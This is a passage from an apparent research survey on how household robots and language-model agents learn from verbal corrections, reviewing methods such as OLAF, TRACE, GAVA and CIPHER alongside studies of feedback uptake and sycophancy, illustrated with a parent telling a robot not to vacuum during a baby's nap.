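Such a summary could be useful to a household robot because it would cover both the blender and the vacuum cleaner without any lookup. But FLEx needs known correct answers to find errors and check the explanations. A parent's objection can provide the correct answer for one Saturday, and the robot may not have another case to check against for weeks.

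### Training the correction into the weights

A robot controller that takes camera images and has no prompt can't store a correction as a paragraph of advice, so it needs another method. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents one called OLAF. A person stops the robot and types what it should have done, such as moving closer to the cup. GPT-4 uses this correction and the positions of the robot and objects to choose a movement from a short list of simple ones. Because people take a second or two to react, OLAF adds the movement to the robot's recorded actions from just before the stop. It then retrains the controller on the altered recording and the original data.

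Liu and colleagues give a good reason to train the controller on corrections rather than store them as text. If someone says "Move to the left" because the goal is on the left, following that instruction literally will be wrong the next time, when the goal is on the right. Training links the movement to what the camera saw, so the controller can learn to move left only in situations that look similar.

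On four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 46% after retraining on the unaltered recordings and 64% after retraining on the same recordings with detailed remarks. When GPT-4 chose the movements without seeing the remarks, the average was 55%. So about half of the gain came from what the person said, and the other half came from knowing when the person had stopped the robot and from what GPT-4 could infer about the task without the remarks.

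Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, used spoken corrections more directly. Their robot has one network that issues short commands in words, such as "pick up the sponge", and another that carries them out. A person's spoken command overrides the first network's. The researchers record these spoken commands with the camera images and later retrain the first network on them, leaving the second unchanged. On packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, retraining raised success at the various stages by 15 to 45 percentage points. The first network also began to issue corrections without a person's help, such as a command to open the gripper wider before a second attempt at a grasp. The robot did only slightly better with live corrections from a person than it did after retraining, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from the second network.

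The corrections in both systems are instructions, so the robot learns what to do in similar situations but not why. Several newer systems extend the approach but still don't teach the robot why. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), a person corrects the arm by nudging it, the system translates the nudge into a verbal command, and the controller trains on the result. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a model to instruct a frozen vision-language-action model, much as Shi and colleagues do, but finds good instructions by trying them on the controller. *TTT-VLA* (2026) mentions $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a controller that improves through reinforcement learning from its own experience and from human corrections.

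Researchers also train language models on verbal criticism, though the critic is often another model. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model writes a draft, a judge criticises it, and the model writes a second version in response. Training on both versions teaches the model to do better without the criticism. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges such methods by how much of the criticism they keep, from the whole text down to a single score. A method that keeps only a score would reduce "the baby is asleep" to the equivalent of "not now".

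Retraining also takes time. *VLRLA* (2026) estimates that collecting the data for an update takes tens of minutes to hours and a lot of human effort. Its method keeps the weights fixed and has the controller use a memory of past attempts and their rewards. When the child stops napping, the parent can also delete a stored sentence, but there is no comparable way to delete one correction from a network's weights.

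### How far should one reason reach?

Suppose the parent says "don't vacuum, the baby is asleep", and the robot wants to keep a rule. It could take the sentence to be about vacuuming, about noise or about the hour, and each reading goes wrong in both directions:

| Rule the robot keeps | What it wrongly permits | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Never vacuum while the baby is asleep | running the blender during the nap | vacuuming the car in the driveway |
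| Make no noise while the baby is asleep | turning on the nursery light to put away laundry | the white-noise machine that helps the baby sleep |
| Don't vacuum at one o'clock | vacuuming at three, when the nap runs late | vacuuming at one when the baby is at the grandparents' |

The parent doesn't want the baby to be woken. That isn't a rule about any particular action, so the robot has to work out each time whether an action would wake the baby. It can do this only if it separates the two things it learned on Saturday. It should store the fact that loud noises wake the baby, which will stay true for months, and check again whether the baby is asleep, because that will change in an hour or two.

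The systems above don't reliably make this separation. In one of DROC's test pairs, the robot learns while putting away a book that a white shelf is full, and uses this later when putting away a DVD. That is correct until someone clears the shelf. DROC updates its record after its own actions, but would miss a change that a person makes.

MEMO's filing system has a different problem, because it sorts remarks by action and object, while the reason for the parent's remark about the baby is noise. Suppose MEMO files the remark under "vacuum" and "floor" and weights the two equally. With invented similarity scores, mopping the floor might get 0.7 for the action and 1.0 for the object, or 0.85 overall, while blending a smoothie might get 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15 overall. The robot would then retrieve the remark before mopping, which is quiet, but not before using the blender, which is loud. MEMO avoids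 this only if the language model also writes a general entry, such as "keep quiet while someone is asleep", when it first receives the remark.

Merging could make things worse. If nobody is napping at one o'clock on most days, vacuuming then usually succeeds and leaves a working template. The parent's remark conflicts with that template, so the merging step might drop the remark. Code that has worked is a good check on remarks about how to open a toaster, the kind Christie and colleagues collected, but it is poor evidence of whether anyone minded an action.

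FLEx's check rejects explanations that are too weak to change the answer, but it also misses those that change too many other answers. For example, "Never vacuum again" would pass because it fixes Saturday's plan. Testing each explanation on cases that the model already got right would catch some such explanations and take little extra work.

### Widening a correction by common sense

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, deals most directly with scope. Its robot plans with a weighted list of features, like the self-driving car in QuickLAP, but a sentence can also change which features are on the list. GPT-4o makes up to three edits after each correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds distance from the laptop, widens this to distance from any electronic device, and then removes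 features that don't seem to matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

In the nap example, the first edit might add the noise of the vacuum cleaner near a sleeping baby, the second might widen this to loud machines in general, and the third might remove the time of day. These edits would avoid most of the mistakes in the table above.

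In experiments on seven small navigation problems, the method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. On the problem that only required widening a feature, it scored 0.91, while a method that could only add features scored 0.59 and one that could only remove them scored 0.70. GPT-4o scored 0.72 when asked to rewrite the whole list at once. In a simulated arm task with five corrections in a row, the method learned the right preference after one or two and kept it as the objects on the table changed. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they picked up irrelevant features and fitted the latest situation too closely.

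These tests also penalise some overgeneralisations. In one kitchen, the robot has to avoid a hot stove and kettle but not the fridge, so widening "stove" to "appliances" would be a mistake. But the preferences are all ones that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or candles away from tissues. The 12 people who tried the system also taught it preferences set by the experimenters. The paper acknowledges that the method breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. For example, a baby may sleep through the dishwasher but wake at the sound of a drawer, so the common-sense assumption that louder things are more likely to wake a baby would be wrong about both.

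### Testing a rule before keeping it

The alternative to guessing the scope is to treat a remark as evidence and look for more. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, do this with an algorithm called TRACE. They assume that the user has a few hidden requirements, all of which appear on a finite list of candidates. TRACE looks for them as follows:

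1. It reads each piece of feedback for a requirement that the user might have. "I wanted something from the 90s" suggests a film from the 1990s. This goes on a list of proposals, and TRACE doesn't enforce it yet.
2. It adds one proposal to the requirements it has already accepted, and makes suggestions that satisfy all of them.
3. If the user's reply to any suggestion contradicts this set, TRACE rejects the proposal. If the proposal survives a fixed number of tests, TRACE accepts it and goes on to the next one.

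If each test has probability $q$ of contradicting a wrong requirement, the requirement passes $m$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^m$, which is about 3% for $q = 0.5$ and five tests. TRACE saves time by taking proposals from the feedback instead of working through the whole list. In a code-breaking game with 60 candidates, it tried 18 on average when it could use the requirements named in the feedback, and 51 when it could only tell whether the feedback contradicted its current guess.

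The main test was film recommendation. TRACE succeeded in 73% of runs when limited to 20 recommendations and 86% when limited to 60, while the best prompting methods with the same feedback reached 42% and 48%. Li and colleagues also compared TRACE with a method that accepts every requirement as soon as the feedback names it. With its standard settings, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs and the other method in 23%. When half of the named requirements were deliberately false, the success rates were 60% and 8%.

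This is strong evidence against immediately turning a single remark into a rule, at least when the system can recognise a contradiction. That condition matters because, in a version of TRACE that relied only on contradictions, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model reduced the share of runs that ever found a suitable film from 57% to 21%. People at home speak freely, so a household robot would need something like the language model to detect contradictions.

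A system may also accept the right requirements but fail to follow them. In a travel-planning test with two language models, TRACE accepted all of the user's requirements in 84% and 86% of cases. The final plan passed every check 16% of the time with the smaller model and 90% of the time with the larger one.

TRACE obeys a rule while testing it, which is useful to the parent because a robot testing "make no noise while the baby is asleep" keeps quiet in the meantime. But this also makes it hard to find out that a rule is too broad. If the robot never vacuums at one o'clock and the floor is clean by seven, the parent may never complain, and the robot will keep the rule. Li and colleagues allow for this in their theory by treating an unnecessary requirement as harmless as long as the best option remains available. That's reasonable for choosing one film, where the requirements stay fixed until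 the user has a recommendation. But a robot that keeps its rules for years will gradually collect restrictions that nobody wanted, and some of them will eventually rule out the best option, for example when one o'clock is the only time left to vacuum.

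## Corrections the model ignores and corrections that are wrong

Most of the systems above assume that the model will use a correction and that the correction is right. Either assumption can be false. The parent may say that the baby is asleep, and the robot may still start vacuuming again ten minutes later. Or the parent may say it without knowing that a grandparent has taken the baby to the park, and the robot then leaves the floor dirty for the guests.

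### Good feedback that doesn't help

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested whether models use good feedback, under conditions that few households could match:

1. A language model answers a question that has a known correct answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, sees the correct answer (and a full solution, where one exists) and explains where the first model went wrong. A filter removes the answer itself from the explanation.
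3. The first model reads the question again, along with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them, and makes another attempt. This continues for up to ten rounds.

The nine tasks covered mathematics, trivia, general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. The five models came from the Llama and Claude families, and the strongest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

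Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the attainable score, which is what a model would get if it used all the feedback it received. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the attainable score. AIME has only 30 questions, so that gap is roughly five to seven questions. On the science questions the gap was 3 to 8 points. The hardest task was multiplication under the rules of base 16, where no model got above 20%.

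Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the two Claude models' remaining errors on four of the tasks. It classified between 63% and 100% of them as failures to follow good feedback. However, some of the feedback was less helpful than "good" suggests. In one example, the question is which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout answers wheat. The feedback mentions "a specific cereal" without naming it, and the model answers wheat again. A parent can name the right answer, so this problem would probably be less common in a household.

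The cause remains unknown, but Jiang and colleagues ruled out several candidates. Models that were more confident in their first answers didn't end up with lower scores. Llama 3.3 was no more likely to ignore corrections about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models didn't do noticeably worse on questions that needed more steps of reasoning, and different models kept getting different questions wrong. Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Having a model write 25 answers and throw out any it had already tried helped more, though scores still fell short.

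Feedback from real users looks much more effective in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a chatbot's response, and had models revise the response with and without seeing the objection. Seeing the objection raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

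These results don't contradict *Feedback Friction*, in which Jiang and colleagues looked at the errors that remain after many rounds of feedback on questions a model keeps getting wrong. Even with feedback, the large model left one issue in nine unresolved, and the small one left nearly half.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each issue was resolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human's on real conversations and found a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge also assessed whether the revision addressed the user's objection, so a model could get credit for giving in to a mistaken one.

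A second experiment is more reliable, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model put specific errors into good responses and therefore knew what the right fix was. Kappa was 0.81 here. They also varied how much the feedback explained:

| Feedback | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
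| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

"Not now" is like the second row, and "do it after six" is like the last. The experiment doesn't test which kind of feedback would help most with later choices.

Models were also poor at recognising when feedback had helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue, and asked the judge which revision was better. It chose the one made with feedback in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A robot that relied on a model to decide which corrections had improved its plans could therefore discard many good corrections.

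### Why a failed action comes back

Every new prompt in *Feedback Friction* included the model's earlier wrong answers, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether these answers were part of the problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gives a reason to suspect they were, at least for small models.

Software agents act through calls, which are written commands to a tool such as a calendar. When a call fails, the agent's software normally adds both the call and the error message to the transcript that the model reads next. This should make the model less likely to write the same call again. Gumaan measured whether it does, and split the effect into two parts. If $C$ is the transcript before the attempt and $a$ is the failed call, then

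$$\log\frac{p(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{p(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{p(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{p(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{p(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{p(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}$$

where "neutral" is a message such as "Call recorded", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the transcript at all. The second is the effect of learning that it failed.

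If the error message worked as intended, the left side would be negative. It was positive for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In a simulated office, the left side averaged 17.4, and the first term accounted for 83% of that. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward.

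Models repeat failed calls because they copy earlier text. They contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier passage that matches the latest words and raise the probability of whatever came next in that passage. Once a model has begun to write a call to the same tool, the closest match is the failed call, so copying favours the same wrong arguments. The error message does little to counteract this. In the simulated office it made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument. When the models had to repair faulty programs, the error messages reduced repetition, but by much less than copying increased it.

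Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks with different ways of recording failures:

| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Delete both | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a description of what went wrong | 16% | 33% |
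| Keep both and block the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option because it left the model with exactly the same text that had led to the mistake. The model always chose the most likely next word, so it usually made the same mistake again. Blocking the call clearly reduced repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model kept the blocked call and added pieces of the error message to it. Instructing the model not to repeat calls raised the number of tasks solved, for unclear reasons, but its effect on repetition was within the margin of error. Replacing the call with a description also had an effect on repetition within the margin of error, though it removed most of the copying effect in the probability measurements.

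A household planner could run into the same problem. If its transcript contains "vacuum the living room" followed by "not now, the baby is asleep", the model could copy the unwanted action. The robot's software could instead record that the parent wants quiet during the nap. However, Gumaan tested only error messages from software, and no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters. Within each family of models, the effect was weaker in the larger model, so copying may matter little in the largest models. The risk is greatest for a household that runs a small model on the robot itself.

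### Rules that reverse custom

The largest current models do seem to follow household rules, even unusual ones. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had such models control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes. In one set of episodes, the robot helps a family celebrate Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and receives the family's rules in advance.

A model could pass these episodes just by knowing Korean customs. To check this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders, and ran seven models on each. Models passed 57 of the 77 combinations under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 under the reversed rules too. This is good evidence that current models will follow an explicit rule over custom. But the rules came from one family's holiday, and the robot had them from the start, so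 the test doesn't show what happens when someone objects to an action the robot has already begun.

Other episodes in LUDIUS test that directly. In one, the robot has just picked up a grapefruit drink when a resident says they don't drink it any more, and the robot has to put it back in the fridge. Kim and colleagues report that the best model from each of six developers passed, on average, about 88% of the episodes in which someone changed or withdrew a request, one of the highest rates among the 15 social skills tested.

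A model can also accept a correction but fail to act on it. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, aimed at the right response in 56% of the Seollal episodes but passed only 37%. It often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so nobody heard the reply. The person giving the correction would think the robot had ignored them.

### When the person is wrong

Following the Seollal rules is right because each family can decide whom to serve first. But a parent can be wrong about whether a baby is asleep. Sycophancy is agreeing with a claim because a person made it, even when the claim is false. The opposite fault is stubbornness, which is rejecting a correction that is right.

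The two faults trade off against each other unless the model can tell true corrections from false ones. Suppose a share $t$ of corrections are true, and the model accepts a share $a$ of the true ones and a share $b$ of the false ones. The share it handles correctly is

$$A = t\,a + (1-t)(1-b)$$

A model that can't tell true corrections from false ones accepts both equally often, so $a = b$. If half the corrections are true, $A$ is 0.5 however compliant the model is, because a more compliant model rejects fewer true corrections but accepts equally many more false ones.

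A single accuracy figure can also hide sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the parent is right 90% of the time. A robot that accepts every correction handles 90% of them properly. Another robot accepts 95% of the true corrections and 60% of the false ones, so it scores $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.895$. Its score is slightly lower, even though it catches 40% of the parent's mistakes and the first robot catches none. Tests therefore need to report the acceptance rates for true and false corrections separately.

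*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SycoBench-600, a benchmark that tests whether language models ignore valid corrections or accept wrong ones. It points out that most tests of this kind score answers to fixed questions, whereas a robot can check its surroundings. Most research on correcting robots, including the methods of Sharma and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, treats the person's correction as right.

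LUDIUS offers a rough comparison for household robots. Some of its episodes involve false beliefs, such as one where a resident has a rotten apple thrown away while another resident is out, and the second resident then asks the robot to bring the apple. The robot should explain that the apple is gone, and it fails if it goes along with the false belief. Kim and colleagues group these episodes with others about what people know, believe or feel. The same six models passed an average of 66.1% of the episodes in this group, and individual models ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%.

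That is about 22 points lower than their pass rate when someone changed or withdrew a request. The gap suggests that current models are better at doing what people ask than at noticing when people are mistaken. A robot can also fail these episodes by losing track of who saw what, so the gap isn't a measure of sycophancy.

### Accept, reject, inspect or ask

Cheng and colleagues propose that a robot choose among four responses to a doubtful correction: accept it, reject it, inspect the place it refers to, or ask the person about it. The robot asks because the correction may be false, not because the scene is ambiguous. Their system, GAVA, estimates the expected loss of each response and picks the one with the lowest.

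Let $\pi$ be the probability that the claim is true, $C_{FA}$ the cost of accepting a false claim, and $C_{TR}$ the cost of rejecting a true one. Then

$$R_{\text{accept}} = (1-\pi)\,C_{FA} \qquad R_{\text{reject}} = \pi\,C_{TR}$$

Asking has a cost of its own, $C_{\text{ask}}$, and it might not settle the matter. If the person gives a usable answer with probability $\gamma$, and a usable answer is right with probability $\eta$, then

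$$R_{\text{ask}} = C_{\text{ask}} + (1-\gamma)\min(R_{\text{accept}}, R_{\text{reject}}) + \gamma(1-\eta)\left[\pi C_{TR} + (1-\pi)C_{FA}\right]$$

The second term covers cases where the robot gets no usable answer and must fall back on accepting or rejecting, and the third covers cases where it follows a wrong answer.

Inspecting costs $C_{\text{look}}$ and settles the question with probability $\rho$. Let $r_0$ be the lowest of the three losses above. Then

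$$R_{\text{inspect}} = C_{\text{look}} + (1-\rho)\,r_0$$

and the value of inspecting is $r_0 - R_{\text{inspect}}$. GAVA inspects only if this is above zero.

In one of the test cases, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person claims that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. GAVA works through it as follows:

1. The robot has no evidence either way, so $\pi = 0.5$. Both kinds of mistake cost 1, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5.
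2. Asking costs 0.25. GAVA assumes here that the person always answers and is always right, so the expected loss is also 0.25.
3. Inspecting costs 0.10 and is certain to settle the question, so its expected loss is 0.10. It is worth 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 more than asking, which is the next-best option.
4. The robot goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, which proves nothing. It opens the door, and the simulator lists everything inside: a glass bottle and a plate.
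5. Because the list is complete and has no saltshaker on it, GAVA rejects the claim.

Asking is less useful if the person is unreliable. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues used medium reliability, with $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.9$. With those values, the loss from asking about the saltshaker would be 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.47, hardly better than guessing, and inspecting would be worth 0.37.

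The last step in the saltshaker case depends on the robot knowing that it has seen everything in the cabinet. When Cheng and colleagues stopped GAVA from treating an object's absence from a complete list as evidence, it accepted true claims after checking them but never rejected a false one. Its accuracy on the claims it settled was 100%. A robot with an imperfect camera would face a similar problem, because it might overlook a saltshaker behind the plate.

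The formulas can also assign different losses to the two mistakes. Suppose waking the baby has a loss of 10, delaying the vacuuming for no reason has a loss of 1, and checking the baby monitor has a loss of 0.2. The parent is right 90% of the time. If the parent says "the baby is asleep", accepting has an expected loss of 0.1, so the robot should stop without checking. If the parent says "the baby is awake, go ahead", accepting has an expected loss of 1.0 and rejecting has one of 0.9. Both are higher than the loss from checking, so the robot should look at the monitor first, even though the parent is just as reliable as before. Following a correction is usually safe when it tells the robot to stop, and riskier when it tells the robot to carry on.

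### What inspecting saved

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. They stopped the robot at 162 points early in its tasks and gave it a true claim about where an object was or a matching false one. Accepting every correction was right half the time, and so was rejecting every one. Accepting only the corrections the robot could carry out did no better, because the robot could reach the false location as easily as the true one.

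In the main experiments, each robot action carried a penalty of 1, a question typically carried a penalty of 1.75, and a wrong decision carried a penalty of 6. The most successful version of GAVA also started with a better guess than 50:50. It counted where objects had been in training games, so if mugs were usually in cabinets, it gave more weight to a claim that a mug was in one. It could therefore accept or reject some claims without checking.

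After a first experiment with 340 scenarios, Cheng and colleagues fixed the method and repeated the test on 308 new ones. The table shows the difference in average total cost between GAVA and other policies in the second test. Negative numbers mean that GAVA's cost was lower.

| Compared with | Difference in cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always inspecting | −0.577 | −0.765 to −0.321 |
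| GAVA with a 50:50 first guess | −0.517 | −0.714 to −0.252 |
| Accepting or rejecting on the first guess alone | −0.639 | −1.275 to −0.166 |
| The same first guess, with asking but no inspecting | −0.208 | −0.630 to 0.224 |

The first two savings replicate the earlier experiment and amount to about half a robot action per correction. They led to four wrong decisions in 308, whereas relying on the first guess alone led to 32.

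The last row matters most for deciding whether a robot should go and look. The other policy had the same information and could ask the person, but couldn't inspect anything. The two policies had equal costs at 63 of the 77 points where the robot was stopped, and the interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show whether inspecting adds anything once a robot has a good first guess and can ask. When GAVA started from 50:50 in an earlier test, being able to inspect lowered the cost by 1.80. Inspecting therefore seems most useful to a robot that knows little about the home.

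Even this may not carry over to real homes. There were no human participants, only simulated speakers who made claims from templates. Their false claims named another location the robot could reach, which may not resemble the mistakes people make. The first guess was also unrealistically easy, because it was between the claimed location and a single alternative, and one of the two was always right. Every policy finished every task, so the penalty for a wrong decision was a number Cheng and colleagues chose, not harm they observed. Looking also had little downside in the simulation, whereas a real robot that opened the nursery door to check on the baby might wake it.

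### Facts and preferences

GAVA can check whether a saltshaker is in a cabinet, but when a parent says "I don't want you vacuuming at one," the robot can't look anywhere to find out whether that's true. Rejecting the statement as false would make little sense, because the parent is the authority on what the parent wants. That leaves only two of GAVA's four responses, accepting and asking. Asking again isn't an independent check, since people's answers to the same question can change, as they did in Xu and colleagues' study.

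This may make many everyday corrections impossible to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they had a model filter out cases such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed the filter. The rest may not all have been preference, but a robot would have had no way or reason to verify the vegan user's objection.

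Many corrections combine a factual claim with a preference. When a parent says "Don't vacuum, the baby is asleep", the robot can use the baby monitor to check the claim but not the preference. If the parent had only said "not now", the robot would have had nothing to check. GAVA handles each claim in a correction separately, so in principle it could reject the claim about the baby and keep the preference. Cheng and colleagues have checked that the software can do this but haven't tested it in their experiments. If the monitor shows that the baby is awake, the robot still shouldn't vacuum, because the parent may want quiet for another reason. It should tell the parent that the baby is awake and ask whether to go ahead.

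## Explaining an action that a person has chosen

When a parent moves the vacuuming to half past six in the app without saying why, the robot has to infer the reason. Models can easily produce a sensible reason for almost any action, but it's much harder to tell whether that was the person's reason.

### Running GRACE in reverse

To have GRACE's network explain a person's nine scores, Doğan and colleagues fill the seven inputs that would normally hold the reason with 0.5, the neutral value, and the network returns seven new numbers. They publish the strongest three for each of three randomly chosen scenes that the network hadn't seen in training:

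| Scene | Some of the person's scores | Reasons returned |
|---|---|---|
| A: one person in the room | 5 for vacuuming, 5 for mopping | safe (0.82), not crowded (0.80), robot far from people (0.80) |
| B: several people, by the network's account | 1 for vacuuming, 1 for mopping, 5 for starting a conversation | robot too close (0.73), crowded (0.72), robot facing people (0.68) |
| C: someone lying on a sofa | 2 for vacuuming, 5 for mopping | people unavailable (0.72), robot capable (0.62), robot not facing people (0.57) |

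The network's only information about the scene is the scores, so it is somewhat impressive that "unavailable" fits the person on the sofa. Doğan and colleagues present the outputs as probabilities, but the actual probability that a person would mention each reason is probably lower. During training, each target was 0, 0.5 or 1, and the output that minimises the cross-entropy is the average target among people with similar scores. An output of 0.57 could therefore mean that 14% of these people mentioned the robot facing away and 86% didn't mention its direction, since 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.57. By the same calculation, 0.72 could mean that 44% mentioned people being unavailable.

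Scene C also shows that the network can't give reasons outside its seven subjects. Someone who objects to vacuuming but is happy with mopping may well be thinking of the noise, which isn't one of the seven, so "unavailable" is about the closest reason the network can give. The network also returns one set of reasons for all nine scores, without indicating which reason goes with which action. "Robot capable" might explain the 5 for mopping, but it is an odd reason for giving vacuuming a 2.

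Doğan and colleagues judged these explanations only by reading them and comparing them with the pictures. A reason can fit the picture without being the one the person had in mind. The dataset contains people's written reasons for their scores, so they could have reported how often the network's reasons matched and whether it did better than always guessing the most common reasons, but they did not report either.

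### How far an action narrows down the reasons

A longer list of subjects would help, but several reasons on it could still lead to the same action. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reason $r$ once someone has chosen an action $a$:

$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(a \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The prior $P(r)$ is how likely the reason was before the person chose anything. The likelihood $P(a \mid r)$ is the chance that someone with that reason would choose that action.

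Suppose someone forbids vacuuming, and the robot considers three possible reasons. All the numbers are invented:

| Reason | Prior | Chance of forbidding vacuuming | Probability after the ban | Chance of allowing mopping | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is asleep | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| The room is crowded | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Something else | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

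For sleep, the prior times the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. For crowding it is 0.3 × 0.6, which is also 0.18, and for the rest it is 0.05. Dividing each by the total of 0.41 gives probabilities after the ban of about 0.44 for sleep, 0.44 for crowding and 0.12 for the rest. Sleep and crowding tie because a sleeping person is a stronger reason not to vacuum, but crowded rooms are more common. A model that gives the explanation "you don't want to wake anyone" at this point would be wrong more than half the time, however well the explanation is worded.

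Then the robot learns that the same person allows mopping. Mopping is quiet but gets in people's way, so the person is much more likely to allow it if someone is asleep. The products become 0.144, 0.018 and 0.025, and the probability that someone is asleep rises to 0.77.

Asking about a second action helps only if the likely answer depends on which reason is correct. Folding laundry is both quiet and out of the way, so permission to fold it would leave sleep and crowding roughly tied. Mopping is a good action to ask about because either answer breaks the tie. If the person had forbidden mopping too, crowding would have risen to 0.73. Averaged over both answers, asking about mopping raises the accuracy of the robot's best guess from 44% to about 75%.

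GRACE's network gets scores for nine actions at once, which should narrow down the possible explanations much further. But the scores aren't independent. Someone who dislikes having the robot around will give every action a lower score, so a robot that multiplied the nine likelihoods together as if they were independent would become far too confident. A network trained on real scores can learn how they are correlated, if it has enough examples.

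The robot could also ask for the reason. Suppose the person gives the true reason 95% of the time and otherwise names one of the other two at random. If the answer is "someone is asleep", the probability of sleep rises from 0.44 to 0.97, so one question about the reason is more useful here than one about mopping. The person can also give a reason that isn't on the list. "Something else" covers everything from a headache to a broken vacuum cleaner, and the robot can't work out which it is from evidence about mopping, however much it collects.

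Asking about actions is still useful. A robot can look through a person's past choices when nobody is there to ask, and it can act on permission to mop immediately. Sometimes it doesn't need to know the reason. If the only other job on Saturday is folding laundry, the robot would do the same thing whether the reason was sleep or crowding.

### Inferring preferences from edits

Someone who rewrites a text provides much more evidence than someone who forbids one action, because a rewrite contains dozens of small choices. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use these choices to infer what a person wants from a writing assistant. They call the general setting PRELUDE. The assistant writes a draft, the user edits it, and the assistant pays a cost equal to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user had to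 insert, delete or replace. Their method for reducing this cost, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, either one or five, and looks up the preference it inferred for each.
2. If there are several, a language model combines them into one description, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. The model writes a draft that follows this description, and the user edits it.
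4. If the user changed a lot, the model gets both versions and writes the preference that best explains the edits. If the user changed almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it had used.
5. CIPHER stores the result with the document for next time.

The fourth step infers the reason for a user's action. It has to handle cases where the user edits the draft only lightly separately, because a model given two nearly identical texts will infer that the user has no preference, when in fact the draft already satisfied the user's preference.

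Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points for summaries of Wikipedia pages. The table shows the total cost, and how often the inferred preference was closer to the hidden preference for that type of document than to those for other types. BERT and MPNET are two ways of measuring how similar documents are.

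| Method | Cost, summaries | Cost, emails | Right preference, summaries | Right preference, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 | – | – |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 | – | – |
| CIPHER, one past preference (BERT) | 37,637 | 12,634 | 57% | 49% |
| CIPHER, five past preferences (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 | 48% | 36% |
| CIPHER, five past preferences (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 | 48% | 47% |
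| Hidden preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would pick the right preference 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails, so CIPHER clearly learns something about users' preferences. Describing the preference in words worked better than showing the model the edits, and a user can also read the description and correct it. But even the best version left the user with about five times as much editing as a model that was given the preference.

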